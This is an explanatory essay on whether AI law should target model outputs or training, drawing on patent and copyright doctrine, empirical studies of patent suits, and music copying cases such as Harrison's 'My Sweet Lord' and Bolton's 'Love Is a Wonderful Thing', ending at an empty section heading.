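# Regulating AI by what models output or by how they were trained

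## What is the difference between judging an AI system by its output and by its training?

An output-based rule makes someone liable for what an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced or did, however it was trained. A training-based rule governs the data or process used to build a model, and a firm can break it even if no output ever does harm. Courts and legislatures face a choice between the two kinds of rule in disputes over copied books and songs, and also over defamation, discrimination, dangerous advice and the acts of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision.

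Intellectual property law involves a version of this choice. A patent owner can win against a rival who never saw the patented invention, whereas a copyright owner has to show that the defendant copied. The choice is more complicated for AI because many people contribute to each output. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count over 1,200 AI bills that US state lawmakers introduced in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. They argue that a rule works better the more precisely its drafters identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. To do this, drafters need some idea of what each contributor does.

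### From collected data to output

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes the making of generative AI (systems that produce text, images, music or code on request) as a supply chain of eight stages. Writers, musicians and photographers create works, and someone turns those works into computer files. Both steps long predate AI. Next, someone gathers the files into a training dataset, often by scraping, which means using a program to copy material from websites in bulk. The people who assemble a dataset are not always the ones who train on it. The image generator Stable Diffusion, for instance, was trained on datasets assembled by a non-profit called LAION. LAION's largest dataset contains captions and web addresses, not pictures, so whoever trains on it has to download the pictures. It can therefore take some work to establish who copied a particular photograph.

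The developer is the firm that trains the model. It designs a network of small connected calculating units and runs the dataset through it. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. When the model makes a mistake on a training example, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make that mistake less likely, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. The finished model is a very long list of these numbers, not an archive of the dataset, although it sometimes retains passages or images closely enough to reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation.

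The scale of training matters for the law because it limits what anyone can know about a model's origins. BLOOM, an openly released language model with 176 billion weights, took three and a half months to train on 1.6 terabytes of text, and leading developers now use far more computing power. According to Lee and colleagues, practitioners have no effective way to learn everything in a dataset that large, and many datasets carry no record of where each item came from.

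Training usually continues after this first long run. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised body of data, and a different organisation may do it. For example, LMSYS Org made the chatbot Vicuna by taking Llama, a model that Meta had released, and fine-tuning it on conversations that users had held with ChatGPT. A later party can also use fine-tuning to remove the original developer's safeguards.

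Lee and colleagues call a model "an inert artifact" until someone builds it into a service. The firm that does this, the deployer, adds a chat window, filters that block some requests or answers, and perhaps web search. GPT-5, for example, is a model, and ChatGPT is the product built around it. When a user types a prompt, the system generates an output that depends on the model's weights, the deployer's additions and the prompt. One company may fill several of these roles. Developers also use feedback from users to adjust their models and can put outputs into the next training dataset.

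*Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of generative AI contracts, found that every service it analysed assigned the rights in outputs to users, and that the terms placed liability for prompts and outputs on users alone. Such a clause may settle who is responsible as between a provider and its customer, but it does not ordinarily bind a third party who never agreed to it, such as a songwriter.

### Three designs

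Under an output-based rule, a court compares the output with what the law protects or forbids, and the claimant doesn't have to prove anything about training. Patent law works this way. *Should Patent Infringement Require Proof of Copying?* describes a patent as a power over everyone who uses the idea, including people who developed the same technology without knowing about the patent. For AI, an output-based rule could forbid a song too close to an existing one, a false accusation, or a dangerous dosage. In *AI and Copyright*, Rao (2026) argues for a similar approach, in which providers should be strictly liable when their models generate work substantially similar to a copyrighted one, and the law should not regulate training data.

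A proof-of-copying rule also starts from the output, but the claimant must show that the defendant's work derives from the claimant's, not just that it resembles it. Copyright law works this way and also requires substantial similarity, meaning that the defendant took too much protected expression. Independent creation, which is arriving at the same or a similar work without drawing on the earlier one, defeats the claim.

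Much then depends on the burden of proof, the duty to establish a disputed fact. Lawyers divide it into the burden of production, which is the duty to put forward some evidence, and the burden of persuasion, which decides who loses if the judge or jury remains undecided at the end. Patry (2005), writing on a copyright blog, objects to lawyers who describe independent creation as a defence that the defendant must prove. Independent creation is a denial of copying, and copying is part of the claimant's case, so the claimant keeps the burden of persuasion on that point even if the burden of production moves. If the evidence about a model's origins is evenly balanced, the claimant loses.

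Resemblance and derivation do not always go together. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes replacing resemblance with a test of counterfactual dependence, under which an output infringes a work if the system could not have generated it without that work in the training data. Formally, if C is the collection of training works and g(C) is everything a system can generate from it, an output x infringes a work c when x belongs to g(C) but not to g(C without c).

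In a toy example, works are points on a line at 0, 3, 7 and 10, and the system can generate anything between works it has seen, so it can reach every point from 0 to 10. Without the work at 10, it could reach only as far as 7. An output at 8.5 therefore depends on the work at 10, although it is not a copy of it. An output at exactly 7 reproduces an existing work but infringes nothing under Liang and Lu's test, because the system could have reached 7 by blending the neighbouring works. Ordinary copyright law would treat the two outputs differently, and Liang and Lu propose their test as a replacement for the current one.

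A training-based rule applies earlier, to how a model is built. It may forbid certain data or require developers to document their sources or follow a set procedure. Parts of the EU's AI Act work this way. The claimant or regulator has to show only that the developer used the forbidden material or skipped the required step. A licensing scheme can shift this burden to the developer, who must then demonstrate compliance before starting. However, Eshaghi (2026) points out in *Regulating inputs, underestimating outcomes* that lawful inputs do not guarantee lawful outputs.

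Many writers contrast "inputs" with outputs, but "input" has several meanings. In copyright disputes it means the training data, and in contracts for AI services it means the user's prompt. Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product*, which argues that frontier AI policy should move towards inputs, uses the term to cover data, computing power, models and the companies that build them. "Training-based" is narrower and avoids this confusion.

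| Design | What someone must prove | Who usually proves it | Earliest breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-based rule | The output or act is of a kind the law forbids | The injured person or rights holder | When the system produces the output |
| Proof-of-copying rule | The output is too similar to a protected work and derives from it | The rights holder | When the system produces the output |
| Training-based rule | The developer used forbidden data or skipped a required step | A regulator or the owner of the data; under licensing, the developer shows compliance | During data collection or training |

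### Fault, timing and mistakes

People often confuse the choice among these designs with the choice between strict liability and fault. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) defines strict liability as a rule under which injurers pay for any harm they cause, whereas under negligence, the usual form of fault, they pay only if they took less care than the court's standard requires. The economist's standard is the level of care that minimises x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and h is the harm.

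In an invented example, a chatbot has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 million injury, an expected loss of $10,000. A $3,000 filter halves the chance and brings the total cost to $8,000. Adding a $4,000 expert review cuts the chance to 0.3% but raises the total back to $10,000, so reasonable care here means installing the filter without the review. In this simple setting, the developer has reason to install the filter under either strict liability or negligence. The two rules differ in who bears the injuries that still happen and in what the court must decide. Under strict liability it must establish the harm and its cause, and under negligence it must also determine what care was worthwhile and what care the developer took.

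Both output-based and training-based rules can impose strict liability or require fault. Patent law combines an output-based rule with strict liability. A person injured by bad advice might instead sue for negligence. The output would still trigger the claim, but the court may consider the developer's conduct during training as evidence of care. A training-based rule can forbid the use of pirated works outright, or only penalise developers who failed to check whether works were pirated. Proof of copying does not prove fault, because a person can copy a work while honestly believing it is free to use.

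Rules about training and rules about output can each be enforced before or after harm occurs. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) distinguishes the stage that a rule targets from the stage at which someone checks compliance. For example, a regulator may forbid lenders to train a credit model on customers' race, but investigate only after the deployed model has produced racial disparities. A regulator can also judge a finished model by its answers to test cases before release, when it has not yet harmed anyone.

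Whether to act before or after harm occurs is an old question in the economics of law. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists four relevant factors: whether officials or private parties know more about the risk, whether injurers could pay in full, whether they would be sued at all, and administrative costs. Curl and Rozenshtein add that prevention is worth more when the harm is hard to reverse, and that rules applied afterwards leave victims to bear the loss before seeking compensation.

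Courts and regulators will make mistakes under any rule. Error costs are the harm done by holding innocent parties liable and by clearing responsible ones. The burden of persuasion affects which error is more common. If claimants must prove copying, some who were copied will lose, and if defendants must disprove it, some who did not copy will be held liable. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that the harm extends beyond the parties, because the risk of unpredictable verdicts discourages firms from useful activity. What counts as an error also depends on the rule's purpose, since holding an independent creator liable is a mistake in copyright law but correct in patent law.

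### Three cases

In Case A, a music generator produces a song very close to an existing one that was not in its training data. The user did not upload or describe the earlier song, and the developer obtained all its data lawfully. An output-based rule that protects songs against close resemblance covers this case, and the owner needs little more than the two recordings as evidence. A rule that requires proof of copying does not cover it, because the new song was created independently. Liang and Lu's test gives the same result, since removing a song that was never in the collection changes nothing. The developer has not broken a training-based rule either. In a real lawsuit, though, the court would not know from the start that the song was absent. The owner would have two similar songs, and the developer might not know everything in its dataset, which could include a cover version under another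 title.

In Case B, a chatbot gives advice that injures someone, and nothing in its training data is unlawful. Language models can make such errors without a bad source because they generate false statements of their own. An output-based rule covers this case, whether it imposes strict liability or requires fault, but someone must still decide who pays. Curl and Rozenshtein use a similar example of a system that generates plausible medical misinformation. They note that the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform that spread the content could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Proof of copying is irrelevant because there is no earlier work to copy. A rule about data does not cover the case, and a rule about process covers it only if the developer skipped a required step, such as a safety test.

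In Case C, a developer trains a model on unlawfully obtained works and the model never reproduces them. A training-based rule covers this case, but an output-based rule does not because there is no offending output. A proof-of-copying rule applied to the outputs also fails, for the opposite reason to Case A, since the developer certainly copied the works but no output resembles them. Liang and Lu's test could still catch some outputs if they depended on a particular book or picture without looking like it.

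Copyright law can nonetheless reach Case C, because making copies for training may itself infringe. At that stage copyright works as a training-based rule. *Generative AI*, an article in the George Mason Law Review, distinguishes infringement in training from infringement in outputs but warns that the two are not strictly separable, partly because a court deciding whether training was lawful may consider how the outputs affect the market for the originals. *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright* (Cooper, Martens and colleagues, 2025) summarises a close real counterpart, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued the developer of the Claude models in the US. The judge held that training on the books was fair use, an exception that permits some copying without a licence, but that the company had infringed copyright by downloading them. The authors recovered $1.5 billion, the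 largest copyright recovery on record, for how the company had acquired the books, not for anything its models wrote.

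## Why does patent law penalise independent inventors when copyright law spares independent creators?

*Copying in Patent Law* (Cotropia and Lemley, 2008) notes that patent law is almost alone in intellectual property in holding independent inventors liable. The reasons it differs from copyright law matter to AI policy, because an output-based rule would put AI developers in roughly the position of inventors under patent law.

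### What each claimant has to prove

To win a copyright case, a claimant must own a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied protected expression from the work. Expression means the particular words, scenes, images or notes in which an author presents ideas. Anyone may reuse the ideas themselves.

Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit, the US appeals court that covers New York, went through these steps in *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn Pictures Corporation* (1936). The claimants had based their play, *Dishonored Lady*, on an 1857 Scottish trial in which a young woman escaped conviction for poisoning her lover. The film company MGM tried to buy the rights but gave up after an association of film producers objected that the play was obscene. MGM then made the film *Letty Lynton*, which it said was based on the trial and a novel about it.

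Nobody disputed the copyright in the play. The film's makers denied under oath that they had used it, but the claimants pointed to the failed negotiations and to detailed similarities as evidence of copying. In both the play and the film, the lover sings a Gaucho song and dies of strychnine, whereas the trial and the novel involved arsenic and no song. The claimants could not own the bare story of a woman who poisons an inconvenient lover, so only their additions to it counted. The court held that the film infringed.

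Hand also used an imaginary poet to explain why a copyright requires originality but not novelty. If someone who had never known Keats's *Ode on a Grecian Urn* composed it anew "by some magic", that person would be an author and could hold a copyright in the poem. Other people could not copy the new poet's version, but they could still copy Keats's, which nobody owns. Since the two texts would be identical, a court would have to know which one a third person had copied to decide whether that person had infringed. The new poet would not infringe even if Keats's poem were still in copyright, because the poet created the text independently. Likewise, the song in Case A resembles one that the generator never encountered.

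US courts have found people liable for copyright infringement even when they copied unconsciously. Some courts also infer copying when two works are too alike for coincidence to be plausible. Even then, the similarity is only evidence, and infringement still requires copying.

A patent owner does not have to prove copying to win an infringement case. A patent ends with numbered claims that define what the owner controls, and a court compares the defendant's product with those claims. If a claim describes a device with parts A, B, C and D, a product with all four infringes and a product with only three does not. A court may also treat a close substitute for one of the parts as equivalent to it, and the Supreme Court held in 1997 that copying is irrelevant to that decision too. The defendant can argue that the patent is invalid because the invention was not new or would have been obvious.

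*Independent Invention as a Defense to Patent Infringement* (Vermont, 2006) describes two inventors who work separately for years and arrive at the same better mousetrap a few months apart. Only one of them gets a valid patent, and once it is granted the other must buy a licence or stop selling. In 2006, US law gave priority to the first person to invent. It now generally favours the first inventor to file an application, but this leaves the other inventor no better off.

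Like copyright law, trade secret law does not penalise independent discovery, because the owner must show that the defendant obtained the secret improperly or in breach of confidence.

### Search, notice and scope

The best-known economic explanation concerns the cost of finding out what other people own. In *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law*, Landes and Posner (1989) assume that an author creates a work only if the expected revenue, less the cost of printing and distributing copies, covers the cost of creating it. This cost of creation, e(z), rises with the strength of copyright protection, z, because authors borrow from earlier authors and stronger protection makes borrowing more expensive.

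If accidental duplication infringed, a careful author would have to search earlier works as well, and e(z) would rise further. Landes and Posner point out that there are billions of pages of copyrighted material, including unpublished works and works in every language. No author could check them all. They then argue that authors would not even try. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novelist has a one-in-a-million chance of accidentally duplicating a protected passage and would owe $50,000 for doing so. The expected liability is five cents, too little to justify any useful search. The rule would not change authors' behaviour, and its main effects would be legal fees and occasional transfers of money from one honest author to another.

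Landes and Posner limit this argument to people who recreate a work independently. Someone who copies by honest mistake is still liable, like a person who trespasses on a neighbour's land believing it is their own. They also note that accidental duplication is rare except in popular music.

They think patents are different because an inventor can search them. The applicant and the Patent Office both look for earlier inventions before a patent is granted, and an examiner can reject an application for something that is not new. The Copyright Office makes no such search, and an author does not have to prove novelty to get a copyright. Inventions are also easier to describe briefly and sort into classes than creative works. Vermont summarises a similar argument by another legal scholar, Clarisa Long. Patents are fewer than copyrighted works, they follow a uniform format in databases anyone can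 search by keyword, and usually only specialised firms are in a position to infringe them. People who want to know whether a melody or a painting is too close to an earlier one have no comparable index.

Copyright's longer term also favours a gentler rule. A US patent generally lasts 20 years from the application date, while copyright in a new work by an individual lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. The difference in scope may explain even more. A patent covers a way of doing something, so engineers who face the same problem can easily arrive at inventions that fall within the same claims. Copyright covers expression, and long passages are unlikely to match by chance. An exemption for independent creation therefore does little harm to most copyright owners but could seriously harm patent owners.

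The claim that patents give fair notice is weaker in practice. Vermont estimated, from practising in Washington in the early 2000s, that a firm could expect to pay between $10,000 and $150,000 for a lawyer's opinion on whether a new product infringes. Cotropia and Lemley examined 193 US patent complaints and found that only 60 alleged that the defendant had known of the patent before the lawsuit. They accept that a duty to search would make sense if patents were easy to identify, interpret and license, but do not think they are. Where searching is this impractical, Landes and Posner's objection to penalising accidental copyists also applies to inventors.

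### The proposed defence of independent invention

Vermont proposed that patent law adopt a limited version of the copyright rule. An independent inventor would have a defence if they had thought of the invention and got it working before receiving notice that someone else had already done so. Notice could be actual, such as a letter with enough detail to build the invention, or constructive, meaning that the first inventor had published those details where people in the field could be expected to look. Constructive notice would deny the defence to some honest inventors who never saw the publication. Vermont accepts this because it is hard to prove that a particular person read a document, and because a rule based on actual knowledge would reward people for avoiding patents and journals.

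His argument for the defence rests on Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Here the hypothesis, A, is that full patent protection pays more than was necessary to bring about an invention in good time, and the evidence, B, is that two inventors reached it independently at about the same time. The theorem is

Pr(A given B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B given A) / Pr(B).

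Suppose, for illustration, that patents over-reward 40% of inventions, and that separate inventors arrive independently at half of these but only a tenth of the others. Convergence then occurs for 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26 of all inventions, and over-rewarded inventions make up 0.20 of that 0.26. Learning that two people made an invention therefore raises the probability that it was over-rewarded from 40% to about 77%. Convergence is common. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both developed the light bulb, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both developed the integrated circuit.

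For these inventions, the defence would turn a monopoly into a market with two sellers. Prices would fall, and inventors would have less reason to duplicate each other's research. Vermont argues that the inventors' expected profit would fall only moderately, and could sometimes rise. In his example, an invention costs $500,000 to develop and brings in $4 million. The large profit attracts a rival, and the race pushes each firm's costs up to $1.5 million. With an even chance of winning, each expects to earn $4 million / 2 − $1.5 million = $500,000. If a weaker patent cuts the revenue to $2 million and this keeps the rival away, the remaining inventor expects $1.5 million. Vermont admits he cannot prove that the reduced reward would always be enough to motivate invention, but he thinks it probably would be in most cases of convergence.

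Mark Lemley, who co-wrote the study of patent complaints, replied sympathetically to the idea in *Should Patent Infringement Require Proof of Copying?* He thought the defence would get rid of "patent trolls", firms that make no products but sue companies that developed the same technology themselves. He also agreed that few defendants would fake evidence of independent work, since outright fraud is rare even when inventors have more to gain from it.

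Lemley's first reservation was that a mistake about incentives would affect some of the most important technologies, since the laser, the aeroplane and the steamboat also had several inventors. He also doubted that Vermont's argument holds where the main obstacle to invention is cost. When researchers are unsure whether an idea will work, those who think it a long shot will not worry much about rivals, and those who think it a safe bet will expect the work to be fairly cheap. But if everyone knows that a drug can be developed for $500 million, and, to add figures to Lemley's example, exclusive sales would bring in $900 million but a shared market only $400 million for each firm, nobody who expects to share the market will start. Lemley conceded that in theory firms should already allow for the risk of losing the race, but he did not think they do so in practice. He also feared that patents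 would be harder to sell if buyers were unsure how many independent inventors might appear.

Vermont's answer, *The Angel is in the Big Picture* (2007), conceded that delaying something like the polio vaccine could do so much harm that society might reasonably overpay for other inventions to avoid it. He agreed that neither Congress nor the courts should adopt the defence immediately, and he accepted the point about drugs, but thought the problem was largely confined to them. US regulators already give a new drug five years of market exclusivity, separately from any patent, and could give more. He rejected the objection about the market for patents, because buyers already face a large risk that a patent will fail in court. He estimated that courts invalidated or refused to enforce almost half of the patents that reached judgment.

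By this stage they disagreed mainly about how far to go. Lemley suggested four smaller reforms, and Vermont assessed each of them:

| Lemley's alternative | Vermont's assessment |
|---|---|
| Spare independent inventors the extra damages for wilful infringement | Fair, but the effect would be small, and it might encourage more racing by making a loss less costly |
| Treat simultaneous invention as evidence that the invention was obvious | Consistent with existing law, but hard to calibrate, and copyists could use it to destroy the patent |
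| Take independent invention into account before ordering a defendant to stop | Similar to the full defence, with a smaller effect |
| Protect people who were already using the invention | Similar to the full defence, with a smaller effect |

Many countries protect some independent inventors by letting a person who was using an invention commercially before the patent application continue to use it in the same way and to the same extent. US law once confined this protection to business methods, and the America Invents Act of 2011 extended it to inventions generally. Merges (2014) expects it to apply in few cases, because the defendant must have put the invention to commercial use more than a year before the patentee filed. An inventor who had finished the work but not yet used it commercially gets no protection.

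Merges also defends the current rule on grounds that do not depend on rewarding inventors. He thinks the incentive argument has lost much of its force outside pharmaceuticals, since a typical patent now covers one small component of a complicated product. His first point is that copying can be hard to detect. Psychologists have found that people given a creative task regularly produce other people's ideas while believing them to be their own, and technical ideas can spread between research groups in the same way. If patent owners had to prove copying, some who deserved to win would lose.

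Merges also argues that a copying rule would change how firms do research. Companies would restrict what their engineers read and hear so that they could later show they had received no outside information, and technical knowledge would spread more slowly. He cites copyright and the law on stolen ideas, where the need to prove copying has already led potential defendants to restrict access to outside material. Vermont's use of constructive notice partly answers this objection, because an engineer gains nothing by avoiding a publication that counts as notice anyway. The current rule also gives some firms a reason not to read patents, because wilful infringement can bring extra damages.

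### How many patent defendants copied?

The case for a defence for independent inventors is stronger if most defendants worked independently. To find out whether they did, Cotropia and Lemley took 100 complaints from each of the federal courts in Delaware and eastern Texas, filed between January 2000 and May 2007, and discarded seven that were unsuitable or unavailable. They also read any amended complaints, in case the patent owner had discovered copying after filing. Then they searched the published opinions in 1,871 patent cases from January 2006 to February 2008. Their count of copying allegations included almost any suggestion that the defendant had used the patent or the owner's product.

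| | Sampled complaints | Cases with published opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 193 | 1,871 |
| Copying alleged | 21 (10.9%) | 129 (6.9%) |
| Of these, generic-drug suits | 13 | 78 |
| Court found copying | Not measured | 33 (1.8%) |
| Of these, generic-drug suits | Not measured | 22 |

Most of the alleged copying involved generic drugs. A manufacturer seeking approval for a generic has to show that it is equivalent to the original drug, so the study treated all such cases as allegations of copying. This may overstate the amount of copying, since the patent might cover something other than the copied active ingredient. In software, only 2 of 67 complaints alleged copying.

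A patent owner does not need to allege copying to win, so a complaint that does not mention it is weak evidence that the defendant worked independently. Cotropia and Lemley reply that owners have good reasons to mention copying if they can. Copying helps to show wilful infringement, for which a court may triple the damages. It is also evidence that the invention was not obvious, and it makes a better story for a jury. In 102 cases where a published opinion discussed copying, they found that 96 of the complaints had alleged it. Without the generic-drug cases, the figure was 41 out of 47. These results suggest that owners who know of copying usually allege it, but they do not cover copying that owners never discovered. Only two amended complaints added an allegation of copying, which could mean either that there was little to find or that the owners had no reason to look.

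The figures from court opinions may also undercount copying. Judges seldom need to decide whether a defendant copied, and the appeals court for patent cases has criticised them for discussing it when deciding infringement. The most obvious copyists may also settle before a judge writes an opinion. Copying came up more often in cases where it was relevant. Of 42 cases in which a court found wilful infringement, seven included a finding of copying. In an older dataset analysed by James Bessen and Michael Meurer, the proportion was much higher, at 30 of 68.

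Cotropia and Lemley conclude that almost all patent suits outside drugs and chemicals concern independent development, and that 90% of suits would disappear if the law punished only copying. Their data show only that patent owners seldom accused defendants of copying under a law that did not require proof of it. If the law did require proof, many owners would search for evidence and some would find it. Others might sue on thin evidence and hope to find more during the case. Cotropia and Lemley recognise that fewer people may copy under the present rule than would under a weaker one. It still seems likely that a large share of software defendants did not copy, given how useful the accusation would have been to patent owners, but the complaints do not show how large that share is.

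### When can a rule ignore copying?

The patent debate suggests some conditions under which liability without proof of copying is tolerable. Someone should check that the protected thing is new before other people have to avoid it, and those people should be able to find the right and understand its limits at a reasonable cost. The right should be short-lived or narrow enough to leave room for ordinary work. Ignoring whether someone copied should also bring some benefit, either because liability leads people to take useful precautions or because copying is so hard to prove that many copyists would otherwise escape. Patents meet these conditions imperfectly, and drug patents meet them better than software patents do.

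If an AI system designs a circuit that falls within a patent claim, the conditions apply as they would to a human engineer's design, and a firm that makes or sells the circuit infringes. AI-generated songs, pictures and prose are different because they may conflict with copyrights rather than patents. No examiner has compared the copyrighted works with earlier ones, no published claims define the limits of the copyrights, and the rights can last for more than a century. Rao's strict liability proposal would therefore give copyright owners something close to a patent owner's power without the examination or the claims.

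AI does weaken the argument from search costs, however. Landes and Posner had in mind an author who cannot read everything, but a developer can use software to compare outputs with millions of works and spread the cost over all its users. A developer also has more reason to search. If the odds of accidental duplication were still one in a million, a service that generated ten million works would produce about ten duplicates and, at $50,000 each, owe $500,000. That could justify paying for a filter, whereas the novelist's expected liability of five cents could not. A filter can only check for works the developer has copies of, though, and a substantially similar melody or character is harder to recognise than a repeated passage. A rule limited to near-identical copies of works in a searchable register would come closer to meeting the notice condition than one that covered every copyrighted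 work.

The search problem largely disappears for defamation and dangerous advice. A developer can know that a chatbot should not falsely accuse someone of a crime or recommend a lethal dose without finding an earlier owner or interpreting a patent claim. The difficulty is knowing which of the system's millions of statements are false.

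## How reliably have courts identified copying in music cases?

Songwriters seldom admit to copying, and there are usually no witnesses. Claimants in music cases therefore rely on indirect evidence, mainly that the songs are similar and that the songwriter had access to the earlier work, meaning a reasonable opportunity to have encountered it. Nobody can give an error rate for the resulting verdicts, because the truth about how a songwriter came up with a melody rarely emerges later. But we can still ask whether the evidence in the best-known cases could support the conclusions that judges and juries drew.

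### Access, similarity and odds

Balganesh and Menell (2022), in *Proving Copying*, treat copying as a sequence of events in which someone becomes aware of a work, reproduces part of it and ends up with something similar. Access is evidence of the awareness, and similarity is evidence of the result. They measure the strength of evidence by its likelihood ratio, the probability of finding it if the defendant copied divided by the probability of finding it if the defendant did not.

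Bayes' theorem, which Vermont applied to patents, shows how to combine the two. In terms of odds, it is

odds of copying = prior odds × Pr(similarity given copying) / Pr(similarity given no copying).

The prior odds are the odds of copying before anyone compares the songs, and they depend on the defendant's access to the earlier song. Suppose they are 1 to 9, a 10% chance, and the similarity is 20 times as likely under copying as under coincidence. The odds of copying then become 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%. If the defendant had much better access and the prior odds were even, the same similarity would raise the probability to about 95%. The table also covers weaker and stronger similarities, and a defendant who had only a remote chance of hearing the earlier song.

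| Prior odds of copying | Similarity 2 times likelier under copying | 20 times likelier | 2,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 999 | 0.2% | 2% | 67% |
| 1 to 9 | 18% | 69% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 95% | 99.95% |

In every row, a civil claimant has to show that copying is more likely than not. This requires a likelihood ratio above 999 in the first row, 9 in the second and 1 in the third. The weaker the evidence of access, the stronger the similarity therefore has to be. American courts called this trade-off the inverse ratio rule.

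The likelihood ratio depends on how unusual the shared features are, so a percentage of overlap can mislead. *There's No Such Thing as Independent Creation* (Buccafusco, 2023) cites a dispute over two hairdressing mannequins that both had a mistaken second hairline. Two manufacturers were unlikely to make the same mistake independently, so this small detail was strong evidence of copying. An entire blues progression shared by two rock songs is weaker evidence, because they may share it only because both are blues songs.

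Very strong similarity can also stand in for separate proof of access, because it is evidence of copying, and a person who copied a song must have encountered it. Balganesh and Menell describe this as one inference built on another. Courts allow it for "striking similarity", when the resemblance leaves no reasonable possibility of independent creation, which is a stricter test than the ordinary civil standard. The inference fails if access was impossible. Buccafusco notes that he has never heard the Wu-Tang Clan album that exists in a single copy, so if he wrote a song like one of its tracks, he must have done so independently. Access cannot replace similarity either, because copyright infringement requires a copy, and a person can know a song well without reproducing any of it.

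The prior odds of copying are easy to set too high. Access to a song does not by itself justify even odds, because a songwriter who has heard it has also heard thousands of others. Suppose she has heard 5,000 songs, and one in ten of her compositions copies one of them. If each song is equally likely to be the source, the chance that a given composition copies a given song is 1 in 50,000, and only a very unusual similarity could make copying more likely than not. The odds should be much higher for a hit she heard every day or a song she named as her model.

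### Copying that composers did not remember

The rule that unconscious copying can infringe dates from *Fred Fisher v. Dillingham* (1924), in which Judge Learned Hand compared the accompaniments of "Dardanella" and Jerome Kern's "Kalua". Both used almost the same ostinato, a short figure that repeats continuously. Kern swore that he had not knowingly taken it, and Hand believed him. But Kern had often heard "Dardanella" shortly before. Hand thought the figures were effectively identical and could find no explanation other than unconscious copying. He held that a copyright owner's rights do not depend on the infringer's good faith.

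*Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976) applied this reasoning to George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord". The owner of "He's So Fine", a 1963 hit for the Chiffons, claimed that Harrison had copied its melody. Both songs repeat a three-note phrase and then a five-note phrase, over the same harmonies. Judge Richard Owen, sitting without a jury, found that Harrison must have known "He's So Fine" because it was on the charts while the Beatles had a number one single. Harrison testified that his song grew out of vamping, or improvising on a few chords, while he sang "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna", but neither he nor the other witnesses could say exactly how the melody took shape. Owen did not think Harrison had copied deliberately, but concluded that the notes had appealed to him because he subconsciously remembered their success in the earlier song. An appeals court upheld the decision against Harrison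 in 1983.

Harrison very likely copied the song, since he almost certainly knew it and the shared sequence was specific. Owen's description of Harrison's mind went further than the evidence. Buccafusco traces such descriptions to Freud and Jung, who thought of memory as a permanent store whose contents could resurface without warning. Later psychologists have found that people never properly record much of what they hear and forget much of the rest. People also credit others with their own ideas, and make the opposite mistake, which Merges described. Jaeger (2008), in *Does That Sound Familiar?*, connects unconscious copying to implicit memory, which affects behaviour without a person's awareness. One patient, whom surgery had left unable to form new long-term memories, improved at a puzzle with practice even though he did not remember having tried it before. Such research shows that a composer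 can borrow unknowingly, but not whether a particular composer did.

Jaeger objects to holding unconscious copiers fully liable, because the threat of damages cannot deter people who do not know they are copying and may discourage them from writing at all. He proposes making unconscious copying a defence that the defendant must prove. This would be fairer to someone like Kern, but a court would still have to decide whether copying took place, and then whether the defendant knew it. Buccafusco rejects a rule limited to conscious copying because, if a defendant denied copying, jurors would go back to guessing from access and similarity.

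### An obscure song and a half-forgotten one

In *Selle v. Gibb*, there was little evidence that the Bee Gees had access to the song they were accused of copying. Ronald Selle claimed that their "How Deep Is Your Love" copied his "Let It End", which he had performed a few times around Chicago and sent to eleven recording and publishing companies. His expert, a music professor, testified that the melodies were too alike for the Bee Gees to have written theirs independently. The Bee Gees called no expert to rebut this testimony, and the jury found for Selle in 1983. The trial judge overturned the verdict, and the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld his decision in 1984.

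The appeals court thought Selle had offered only speculation about access. It was also concerned that two songs can be strikingly similar because both derive from an older one, a possibility the expert had not ruled out. The expert had described how much the songs shared, but had not shown how often the shared notes appear together in other popular songs. The prior odds of copying were very low, and without evidence of how common the shared notes were, the jury could not estimate the likelihood ratio.

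The Bee Gees also had a recording of the session at which they composed the song. A tape cannot capture what a composer half remembers, so Buccafusco doubts that it proved much, but it can still be useful evidence. It might have revealed someone playing the earlier song, or a melody that arrived complete at the first attempt. A tape of the melody developing through trial and error is somewhat more likely if the composer worked independently. Such evidence does favour musicians who can afford to record themselves at work, as Buccafusco says.

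In *Three Boys Music v. Bolton*, the Isley Brothers' publisher sued the singer Michael Bolton, whose 1991 song "Love Is a Wonderful Thing" had the same title as a song the group recorded in the 1960s. The Isley Brothers' song had never been a major hit, but the publisher's witnesses said that radio and television had played it where Bolton grew up, and Bolton admired the group. On a tape of the writing session, he asked whether the new song was too close to one by Marvin Gaye. Apart from the title phrase, the similarities included the instrumental figures, a shifted cadence, the relation between verse and chorus, and a fade at the end. A jury awarded $5.4 million in 1994, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the verdict in 2000.

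The evidence that Bolton had copied was weaker than in Harrison's case. Bolton may well have heard the song as a teenager, but that was more than twenty years before he wrote his own, and many songs fade at the end. According to Buccafusco, people had registered 85 songs with the same title before the Isley Brothers wrote theirs, but nobody seriously investigated whether the Isley Brothers had subconsciously copied one of these. Their registration created a presumption that their song was original, whereas Bolton's registration did not protect him. Buccafusco has found no case in which a defendant defeated a copyright by arguing that the claimant had copied subconsciously.

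The Ninth Circuit's decision to uphold the verdict against Bolton is only weak evidence that the jury was right. An appeals court asks whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict on the evidence, not whether its own judges would have, so it will often uphold a finding they might not have made.

### "Blurred Lines", Led Zeppelin and the inverse ratio rule

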